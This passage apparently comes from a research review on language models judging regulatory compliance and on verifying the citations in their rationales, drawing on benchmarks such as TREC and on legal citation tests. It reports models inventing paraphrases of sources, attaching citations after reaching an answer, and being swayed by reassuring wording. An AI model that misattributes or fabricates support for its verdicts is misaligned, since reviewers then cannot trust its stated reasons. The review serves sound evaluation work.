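| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models are about as reliable as trained annotators, but Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, and compliance requirements are often both. Even if a model correctly judged 90% of the controls that were met and 90% of those that were not, an audit of 240 controls would contain about 24 wrong verdicts.

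The team found two main kinds of error. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge treats partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. It might pass a project because an outside test took place, even though the project never published the result. In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a condition that isn't in the criterion, such as rejecting a valid test because the file contains no certificate. The first error tends to cause false passes, and the second tends to cause false fails.

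Whether a model errs towards strictness or leniency depends on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding logs but lenient with research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient with the logs and strict about facts and formatting in the reports. An organisation that wants a strict judge therefore has to test candidate models on its own documents.

Two smaller comparisons also found that models agreed well with human raters, though the models were grading AI systems' answers, not project documents. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. In *EADC* (2026), a model's scores for 36 answers about legal compliance correlated at 0.82 with human scores and were only slightly higher on average.

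In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked three general assistants and five purpose-built ones 110 questions about the AI Act, and concluded that specialist development alone did not guarantee better answers.

### Leaning towards "yes"

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked language models to comment on 366 faulty programs by school pupils, then had 14 models judge whether each comment was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. They call this *agreeableness bias*. It has little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones is still right about 91% of the time.

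A simple model from *Judging the Judges* (2024) helps to interpret these rates. It assumes that the judge decides correctly on the merits with probability P, and otherwise answers "yes" with probability Y regardless of the facts. Then

> share of valid comments accepted = P + (1 − P) × Y
>
> share of invalid comments rejected = P + (1 − P) × (1 − Y)

Adding the two equations gives P = 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, and Y is then 0.95. The judge behaves as if it assessed about one comment in five and approved nearly all the others without reading them. A compliance system with the same rates would pass 30 of every 40 unmet requirements.

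Voting among the 14 judges helped little. A majority rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

Compliance checkers don't always err in this direction. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system that checks 36 rules on each of 11 loan applications. The system flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions that people had already found, plus some they had missed, and it tended to flag too much rather than too little. The task may explain the difference, because a missing form that a rule names is easier to notice than an error in a convincing comment on a program.

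### Promises and self-description

A model may judge Passage A, the promise of yearly tests, too leniently by treating the commitment as proof that the project kept it. This mistake is easy to make because policies often use the present tense. "Outside bodies test the system every year" could be a rule or a report of what happens, and the sentence alone doesn't show which.

None of the studies here measured how often models confuse the two, but some tested related weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases, including a preference for answers that appeal to authority or sound assertive. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of these biases.

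*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) describes Principle-Bench, a set of 168 invented cases of advertising for crypto investments. A language model judges whether each case satisfies one of two principles set by the UK's financial regulator. Under the principle that firms must deliver good outcomes for customers, an open model with 120 billion parameters judged 74% of ordinary texts correctly. Its accuracy fell to 27%, well below chance, when non-compliant texts also contained reassuring phrases. Under the principle that advertising must be "fair, clear and not misleading", the phrases hardly changed its accuracy (96% without them and 92% with them).

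The two percentages come from only 28 altered texts, with 4 correct verdicts out of 15 and 12 out of 13. The same model wrote the texts it judged, and Sarkar set the labels alone. A second model often gave different verdicts on the altered texts for the first principle, so the weakness may vary between models.

This matters even when nobody intends to deceive, because developers write project documents partly to show their work in a good light, so reassuring phrases are common. Checking each element separately also helps, because a promise such as A doesn't include the date of a completed test.

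### Vague standards

Sarkar's results on ordinary texts also show the effect of a vague standard. Accuracy was 22 percentage points lower for the requirement to deliver good outcomes than for the more specific requirement not to mislead. The published scores suggest that the judge accepted nearly every compliant text and about half of the non-compliant ones. Yet when Sarkar compared pairs of one compliant and one non-compliant text, the judge gave the compliant one the higher score 98% of the time. It ranked the texts well, but its pass mark was too low. An organisation can correct this kind of error by using cases that experts have already decided to set the pass mark.

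Experts also find vague standards hard. In the traffic example, the expert who gave the lowest score wrote that they chose 2 instead of 1 because Article 10 has few clear-cut limits. On an excerpt about risk management in credit scoring, the three experts gave 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answers 2 counts as badly wrong even though its answer is only one point away from one expert's score.

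Vagueness explains only some of the disagreement between models and people. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), five language models compared nine pairs of AI safety policy documents from governments and international bodies. The models rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5 on 15 kinds of activity, such as safety testing or incident reporting. Three AI safety researchers rated two of the pairs, starting from the same lists of extracted activities.

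The models' scores differed from each expert's by one to two points on average, while the experts' published scores differ from each other by only about 0.8 points. Semitsu and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the prompt, which contained no worked examples or detailed scoring guide. Although the scores measure similarity rather than compliance, deciding between "partial overlap" and "largely aligned" is much like deciding between partial and full coverage of a control. All five models were open models of various sizes, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

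### Passages that contradict each other

Suppose Annex 4 dates the latest outside test to 11 May 2024, but a report mentions an outside test in June 2026. Either the annex is out of date or the report is wrong, and the model can't tell which from these two passages alone. If it picks one without mentioning the conflict, its rationale can still cite that passage correctly, but the reader won't learn that the other passage exists.

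There is little evidence on how often this happens. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, treats contradictions within and between documents as subjects of study in their own right. But AIReg-Bench deliberately excludes such contradictions, and the fact-checking systems mentioned earlier did very badly at recognising conflicting evidence.

Simple rules can settle some conflicts between passages. A new version of a policy usually replaces the old one, and a signed test report normally outweighs a summary of it. Developers can write such rules into the prompt, or have the model extract the dates and let ordinary software apply the rules. If no rule fits, the safest verdict is "not shown", with both passages cited and a question for the project team.

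### Knowledge from outside the file

A language model may also fill gaps in the passages with information from its training. Marino and colleagues tested this for the law itself by removing the text of the AI Act's articles from GPT-4o's prompt and leaving only the article number. GPT-4o's weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654, which was still better than o3 mini's score with the full text. GPT-4o had evidently learned much of the Act in training, but such information can become outdated when the law changes. A model trained before the EU postponed the high-risk duties may still apply the old date unless the prompt contains the new one.

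A model's background knowledge can also affect its judgment of a project. Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (2025), asked GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 whether British research projects needed an export-control check. Both models answered "no" for one project, and adding a Dutch university to its list of partners did not change this. Adding a Saudi university instead changed both answers to "yes", and the explanations now referred to American export rules and possible military use.

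The technical description was the same in both cases and both universities are outside the UK, so the explanations relied on assumptions about the partner that the project description didn't contain. Some extra caution may still be justified, because a foreign partner can matter in export control. This single pair of cases shows that the effect exists, but not how common it is.

Instructing the model to use only the supplied passages reduces the problem, as Mohammadi's experiment with missing information showed. It can't eliminate the problem, because the model needs some outside knowledge to understand the passages.

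### Wording, order and repetition

A model can reach different verdicts on the same evidence if the wording of the question changes slightly. Alotaibi and colleagues tried five wordings with the same meaning. GPT-4o's accuracy was 7 percentage points higher with the best wording than with the worst, and LLaMA 3.3's was nearly 12 points higher. These differences amount to about three and five projects, respectively, out of the 43 with a clear answer.

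Prompting the models with a step-by-step list of questions, based on the university's procedure, made more difference. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from an average of 73% to 86% and LLaMA's from 70% to 84%. However, the expert helped refine this prompt after seeing the models' mistakes on the same projects, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The team also asked the models to reconsider their wrong answers, but not their right ones. GPT-4o corrected 4 of 11, and LLaMA corrected none of 11. The test doesn't measure how many right answers the models would have abandoned under the same pressure, which matters in real use because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

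No prompt wording suits every model. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt that told the model to accept a criterion as met only if the text satisfied it explicitly and completely. On coding logs, this prompt raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points. A prompt tuned for one model can therefore make judgments less accurate after an upgrade to another.

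The order in which a language model writes its verdict and rationale also matters, because each token depends on those before it. A rationale written first influences the verdict, while one written afterwards can only defend it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found little support for putting the rationale first when they tested two small judge models on medical and scientific answers. The verdict-first order was the most accurate in five of eight settings, and in seven the rationale and verdict were more consistent with each other than in the rationale-first order. They suggest that a weak model can mislead itself with a faulty critique.

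In compliance checking, putting the verdict first would probably lead to more false passes, because it made the judges recognise more of the met criteria but fewer of the unmet ones. The correct answers in this experiment also came from stronger models, not people. Many current models reason at length before they reply, so the order within the reply may matter less for them.

Checking many criteria in one prompt saves money, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The smaller judge also returned "yes" more often, especially for criteria in the first part of the list. Peng and colleagues found only small, mixed effects on research reports. On coding logs, however, every model they tested this way got worse with four or five criteria per prompt, often by more than ten points. For long project files, one prompt per criterion is safer.

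Some language models change their verdicts when the same material is presented in a different order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asked models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers. The smallest model changed its verdict in 32% of cases and one of the strongest in 14.7%. A compliance system rarely compares two answers, but its builders can run a similar test by reversing the order of the passages and counting how many verdicts change.

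Finally, a model may give different verdicts when it receives the same prompt again, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. A majority vote over several runs reduces this effect, but the gain is limited because the runs tend to repeat the same errors. If errors were independent and each run were right 90% of the time, a majority of three would be right 97% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates the correlation between repeated votes at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another, where 1 means that the votes always agree. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes brought most of the benefit. Voting can't correct an error that the model makes in every run, such as accepting B as an outside test.

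Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different errors. The average overlap between two models' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. A second model would therefore disagree with many of the first model's wrong verdicts, but the disagreement alone wouldn't show which model is right.

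## Does the cited passage support what the rationale says?

Checking a citation is easier than judging a whole case. A reviewer compares the cited passage with the sentence that cites it. Software can make the same comparison for every rationale a system produces, and can find both unsupported and misattributed claims.

The usual standard is *attributable to identified sources* (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023. A claim meets it if a reader would accept the sentence "According to this passage, [claim]". In the four-passage example, a reader would accept "According to D, the latest outside test took place on 11 May 2024", but not the same sentence with A in place of D, because A contains only a promise, even though the date is right. Like sufficiency, the standard doesn't require the passage to be true.

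### One claim at a time

Suppose all four passages reach the model and it writes:

> Not met. The latest outside test took place on 11 May 2024 (A). The project has not published the result (D). The testing laboratory has agreed to repeat the test in January 2027 (C).

The checking software splits the rationale into single claims and pairs each claim with its citation. It then tests whether the cited passage *entails* the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is.

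| Claim | Cited passage | Does it entail the claim? | Does any passage? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest outside test on 11 May 2024 | A | No | Yes, D | Misattributed |
| Result not published | D | Yes | Yes, D | Supported and correctly cited |
| Repeat test agreed for January 2027 | C | No | No | Unsupported |

Three measures summarise the table:

> share of supported claims = claims that some passage supports / all claims = 2/3
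>
> citation precision = correct citations / all citations = 1/3
>
> citation recall = claims that their own citation supports / all claims = 1/3

Precision and recall differ when a claim has no citation or more than one. If the model had mentioned January 2027 without citing C, precision would be 1/2 and recall would still be 1/3. A system can therefore raise its precision by leaving doubtful claims uncited, and its recall by citing many passages for every claim.

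Splitting a rationale into claims can introduce errors. If the software shortens "The project's own team tested the system in March 2026" to "The system was tested in March 2026", the new claim is true but no longer shows why the test doesn't count. Splitting can also distort the score. Adding seven trivial, supported claims, such as "The project has an Annex 4", would raise the share of supported claims from 2/3 to 9/10 without removing the invented one. For a compliance verdict, knowing which claims failed is more useful than knowing what share passed.

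*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. When a cited passage fails the test, the software ranks the other passages, by default with BM25, and tests the top-ranked one. If that passage supports the claim, the software moves the citation there. In the example, it would cite D for the date and flag the claim about January 2027, which no passage supports.

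### Exact quotations

The check that takes the least computation requires the model to quote its evidence word for word, then searches the cited passage for the quotation. The search needs no language model and catches both invented wording and quotations credited to the wrong passage.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a US court filing that cited a real case correctly but credited it with a sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion. Verma also had GPT-5 check citations with deliberately altered page numbers. In 92% of the missed errors that included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a simple text search would have caught those errors.

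A text search can't check a paraphrase, and it accepts an accurate quotation that misleads. For example, the words "tested the system in March 2026" might appear exactly in B, but quoting them alone leaves out who did the testing. The search can also reject genuine quotations because of scanning errors, line-end hyphens or different quotation marks, so the software should ignore such differences.

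### Entailment models and small trained checkers

An entailment model can handle paraphrases, for example by recognising that "unpublished" supports "has not published the result". It is trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Other small models are trained specifically to check claims against sources. The best known is MiniCheck (2024), which matched GPT-4 on its developers' benchmark with only 770 million parameters.

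Goo and colleagues compared five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages with human labels.

| Checker | Type | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttrScore-3B | Small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's check | Part of a literature-search system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | General language model | 46% | 92% |
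| RAGAS | Evaluation toolkit that uses a language model | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | Entailment model | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore accepts almost half of the unsupported claims, while the entailment model rejects three-quarters of the supported ones. But most of this difference comes from the checkers' thresholds. For the three checkers that also produce a continuous score, Goo and colleagues calculated how often a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one. The results were 88% for AttrScore, 90% for the entailment model and 87% for GPT-4o, which are too close to show that any one is better. With a suitable threshold, a small model that runs in-house can check these claims about as well as GPT-4o.

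The reported error rate depends strongly on the choice of checker. On the same answers from scientific research agents, the five checkers judged between about 3% and 18% of citations unsupported. Most of the increase came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad, so a published figure such as "5% unsupported" means little unless the reader knows which checker produced it.

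A checker's error rate also depends on the material. The entailment model rejected 75% of the supported claims in the human-labeled test, but no checker flagged more than about 18% of the agents' citations.

### Choosing the threshold

Goo and colleagues set the threshold with a method called *split conformal prediction*. An organisation collects n citations that experts have found to be unsupported, and decides what share α of such errors it is willing to miss. It sorts their support scores from lowest to highest and uses the score in position k as the threshold:

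> k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 bad citations and α = 10%, k is 90, so the system flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of their scores. If new errors resemble the collected ones, a new bad citation's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 possible positions in that ranking, so the system flags it with a probability of at least 90%.

The guarantee fails if the new errors are harder to detect than the old ones. Suppose the experts' bad examples were random passages from unrelated files. These would get very low scores, so the threshold would be low and a near-miss such as B could score above it. The collection therefore needs to include near-misses. The method also doesn't limit how many good citations it flags.

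### Language models and human assessors

A general-purpose language model can apply the AIS test to whole sentences and explain its answer. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US standards institute NIST, has compared such judgments with those of trained assessors on a large scale.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, analysed answers from 45 systems to 36 questions from web searches. For each sentence, NIST's assessors and GPT-4o read the first cited passage and chose full, partial or no support. On the 22 questions for which the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the totals were:

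| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessors | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 |
| GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 |

GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label in 56% of cases. The label totals would produce 34% agreement by chance, so kappa is only about 0.34. On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72% and kappa to about 0.57. Some of that rise may be because assessors tend to keep a label they are shown.

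The assessors also made mistakes. When another person judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch, their verdicts matched GPT-4o's about half the time and the original assessors' only about a third of the time. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, or had apparently relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or gave "partial support" because the passage had a similar theme. The second error is dangerous in compliance work, since B has a similar theme to a claim about outside tests.

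Models are more reliable for comparing systems than for judging a single citation. In 2024, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems similarly (a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 is identical). Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again found similar rankings with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 17 longer questions, but the model's scores were higher than the assessors'. Counting partial support as half, the best system's citation precision was 0.95 when scored by the model and 0.84 when scored by the assessors. For another system, the figures were 0.68 and 0.41.

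More recent models have been tested on harder material. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. In one case, the report describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. Of the 624 citations, 79% led to a relevant source, but only 18% led to one that supported the claim.

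On factual support, eight language models had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75, too close to establish a winner. Similar scores can conceal opposite kinds of error, however. The published F1 and kappa values imply these approximate rates:

| Model | F1 | Bad citations accepted | Good citations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 14% | 19% |
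| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 2% | 47% |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o were both lenient at TREC, but GPT-OSS-120B was strict here and GPT-4o was strict in Goo and colleagues' test, so leniency again depends on the material. Leung and colleagues' results may slightly overstate Claude Opus 4.6's performance, because votes from it and five other models produced the first draft of the correct labels, though a person reviewed every label.

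Unclear labels add to the uncertainty. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites a comparison of checkers across 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous annotations substantially changed the rankings.

### The right document, the wrong page

Verma's main experiment tested models on the kind of misattribution that is hardest to see. It used about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. The models received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim.

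All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases. When a case was replaced with another from the same opinion, they caught 74–93% of the replacements. They caught only 37–61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Like rerankers, the models matched the subject but often did not verify the exact statement.

A checker's rationale can be as unreliable as the one it is checking. In one example, the claim quoted a court's remark that statements must be analysed in context, but the altered citation led to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with an invented paraphrase. In about two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there.

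Verma then changed the prompt to require a check of quotations and of the exact page. Here are four of the results on court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught, standard → stricter prompt | Good citations flagged, standard → stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 with extra reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
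| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly became more suspicious of everything. Claude Opus 4.6 improved at little cost but still missed almost half of the errors.

When most citations are good, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations lead to the wrong page. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the stricter prompt would catch about 68 of them but also flag 123 good ones, so about one flag in three would be correct.

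The true catch rates may be a little higher. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels in 84–88% of a small sample, and some of the altered pages may have supported the claim by chance.

In a compliance file, the same mistake would be to cite the first page of Annex 4 for a date on its last page. A reviewer can find such an error more easily when citations point to short passages instead of whole documents.

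### Claims that no single passage supports

Some correct claims need more than one passage to support them, so a checker that reads each passage separately will find them unsupported. For example, "The project has broken its promise of yearly outside tests" needs both passage A, which contains the promise, and passage D, which gives the date of the latest test. TREC's assessors read only the first passage cited for each sentence, which may account for some of their "partial support" and "no support" labels.

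Giving the checker all the cited passages together solves this, but it also gives the checker more text to read. Thakur and colleagues tried it informally and had the impression that GPT-4o judged better with one passage at a time. A system could therefore start with single passages and combine them only when none supports the claim on its own.

Claims about missing evidence are even harder to check. For example, no ordinary passage entails "The file contains no outside test from 2026". A strict checker will reject this claim even if it is true, and a lenient one may accept it because it has read nothing that contradicts it. Like a verdict based on a lack of evidence, such a claim needs the support of a complete register or a record of the search that produced it.

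### How often tools cite badly

The best-known figures for commercial products come from Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University, who tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and published the results in 2025. The tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. That count includes both wrong answers and answers whose source didn't support them, so it doesn't give the share of bad citations. The figures are also old, and the products have changed since then.

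At TREC 2025, assessors scored more than 50 entries from research teams. The median citation precision was about 0.44, so the typical entry earned less than half of the possible credit for its citations. The questions were long and had many parts, and the assessors were strict, so the same systems might do better on simple requirements.

More searching doesn't necessarily lead to better-supported claims. Leung and colleagues report an earlier test of 14 models as research agents, in which the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150. Agents that search a project file repeatedly may have the same problem, though the tested agents cited web pages rather than a closed set of documents.

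### Training on the quality of rationales

Developers can also try to prevent bad rationales. RefWalk's answer format attaches each claim to an article. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) used training instead in *Judging by the Rules*. Their model, CALLM, reads sentences from statements companies publish under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. It receives the rules for one criterion, such as approval by the company's board, and answers yes or no with a rationale.

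During training, CALLM writes several answers to each case, and each answer earns a reward:

> reward = correct format + required tags + correct answer + judge's score

Each part is worth at most 1. The judge, a second language model, scores how well the rationale applies the rules, how clear it is and whether it is consistent. Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

Feedback on rationales also improved CALLM's verdicts. Its average F1 over nine criteria was 0.639, compared with 0.559 for the same model trained without the judge's score. CALLM has only three billion parameters, but it also outscored GPT-4o with worked examples, which reached 0.617.

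The evidence that the rationales themselves improved is weaker. CALLM's average score from the judge was 0.74, against 0.53 for GPT-4o, but CALLM had been trained to score highly with this same judge. Five volunteers preferred CALLM's answer in 200 of 270 comparisons, but only two of them had prior knowledge of the field.

According to its published definition, the judge receives the rules, the rationale and the answer, but not the company's statement. It can therefore assess whether the reasoning fits the rules, but not whether the facts match the statement. A rationale that applies the rules correctly to an invented fact could still score highly, so a system like this also needs to check that the statement supports the facts in the rationale.

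It can be hard to tell whether a rationale is wrong, as one published failure shows. A statement said that the boards of all three reporting companies had approved it. CALLM accepted this as proper approval, but the official label was "no" and the judge gave the rationale a score of 0.5. However, the rules, printed in Xu and colleagues' extended version of 2025, allow approval by each company's board. On that reading, CALLM may have been right and the label wrong.

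### The right clause and the wrong verdict

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested whether retrieval helps a model cite the right rule. The test used 93 security risks, some with a description of the measures an organisation had taken. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to name the matching clause in ISO 27002 and in guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They then had to decide whether the measures covered the clause fully, partially or not at all. An expert had set the correct answers, with 31 risks at each level of coverage.

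| Result | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 with retrieval | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct ISO clause | 43.0% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| Correct ENISA clause | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 35.5% |
| Correct coverage level | 59.1% | 65.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Times it answered "covered" | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Retrieval made a large difference when the model could not already recall the text. Without it, GPT-5.1 often named a clause from the right group but not the right clause, an error similar to the legal models' wrong-page errors. Claude Opus 4.6 did not need retrieval for the ISO standard. Without retrieval, neither model could name the right clause in the ENISA guidance, which appeared only in June 2025.

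Retrieving the correct clause didn't ensure that the models chose it. The correct ENISA clause was among the five retrieved candidates for 63.4% of the risks, but the models chose it for only about a third. The correct ISO clause was among the five for 95.7% of the risks.

Better citations also barely improved the verdicts. With retrieval, GPT-5.1 correctly labelled 61 of the 62 risks with partial or no coverage, but none of the 31 with full coverage. Mariyanayagam also reports a relaxed accuracy of 98.9%, which counts "partially covered" as correct for a fully covered risk. In a yes-or-no system that treats partial coverage as "not met", those 31 answers would all be false fails.

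### Supported claims that don't add up to a verdict

The opposite error, a false pass, can also get a perfect score on a support check. In the four-passage example, every claim in the false pass follows from its cited passage, so citation precision is 1.

The reason is that the check covers only half of the argument:

> checked: the passages entail each claim
>
> not checked: the claims together entail the verdict

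A promise, a test by the project's own team and a reference to an annex do not together show that a published outside test exists, even if the model's description of them is accurate.

Results from TREC 2025 show that an answer's citation support and its usefulness can differ widely. The entry with the highest citation precision, 0.84, fully stated only 6% of the essential facts and came last among the 20 entries whose content the assessors had scored by hand. The entry that stated the most, 39%, had a citation precision of 0.36.

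Checking each element separately closes part of this gap if the model must write a cited claim for each one. None of A, B and C entails "An outside body tested the system's error rate between 1 December 2025 and 1 December 2026", so a good checker would catch the false pass, though a weak one might still accept B because the date fits.

Support checks also miss any contrary evidence that the rationale leaves out, and they can't establish whether a cited passage influenced the verdict.

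## Did the cited passage produce the verdict?

A correct citation can still be unfaithful. For example, a model may cite D when the project's own test in B led it to answer "not met". In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term *post-rationalisation* for cases where a model settles on an answer first and then attaches a passage that fits.

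By their definition, a citation is faithful if the model received the cited passage, the passage supports the claim, and the passage had a causal effect on the claim. A system that writes its answer first and searches for citations afterwards cannot meet the last condition. Citations that the model writes as part of its answer can be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

Experiments on one model suggest that citing a source can be partly separate from producing the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B single-fact questions, each with a document that either contained the answer or didn't. They then copied internal signals from one run to the other to see which ones made the model start a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, and less than they had expected on the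 model's internal representation of the answer. The model was small and the questions were short, but relying on matching names would work badly on a project file, where the same names and terms appear in most passages.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions were real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, the system found 30 passages with BM25, reranked them and gave the model the top five. The team then took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so they counted a citation of the altered passage as post-rationalisation.

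The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The 57% comes from one model, one set of questions and the placement with the highest rate, but *The Deterministic Horizon* and other later work quote it as a figure for current systems in general.

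Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the correct article was still in the prompt.

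They also added a control that the original lacked, running the same prompt without the planted words:

> effect of planting = share of altered passages cited − share cited without the planted words

The control result depends on where the words go. When they go into a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited, the result is zero by construction, because taking them out restores the original prompt and the model, which always chose its most probable next token, repeats its original answer. When they went into a passage from an unrelated question, the result was 0.2%.

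The control, which omits the planted words, matters most when the model already cites the passage for another sentence. On the Wikipedia search queries, the model cited such passages somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases without the planted words and in 58 (84%) with them, so the 84% does not by itself show post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the relevant claim, the rate was 13%. The 55% in the original study comes from this same kind of placement, so it is hard to interpret without a control.

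### Why 57% became one in seven

The control is zero for the placement that produced the 57%, so it can't explain the difference between the main figures. Khan and Bhuyan found 14.0% for that placement, using questions from the same source.

Part of the difference comes from scoring. Wallat and colleagues looked only at answers in which the old phrase reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. The phrase reappeared in 60–74% of answers in Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, so keeping only those answers would have raised their 14.0% to about 23% at most. If they had also accepted a citation anywhere in the answer, the 14.0% would have been 17.8% and the maximum about 30%. Scoring therefore explains well under two-thirds of the gap.

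The rest must come from the models and their instructions. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only in place of the correct one. Command R+ could attach several passages to one phrase, so it could cite both. The citation limit probably made a large difference, but nobody has tested it separately.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that both figures could have a more innocent explanation. The altered passage contains words planted from the claim, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiments show how easily wording can lead a model to cite a passage, but not where the model's answer came from.

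Khan and Bhuyan mainly asked whether reinforcement learning improves citations. They compared the base model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of claims for which the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
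| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The study summarizes the rate as one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, which fits two of the three sets. The base model's rate across all three is about one in eight. None of the agents was reliably better than the base model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, because training rewarded correct answers but never correct citations. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but smaller gains remain possible. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to run their own searches.

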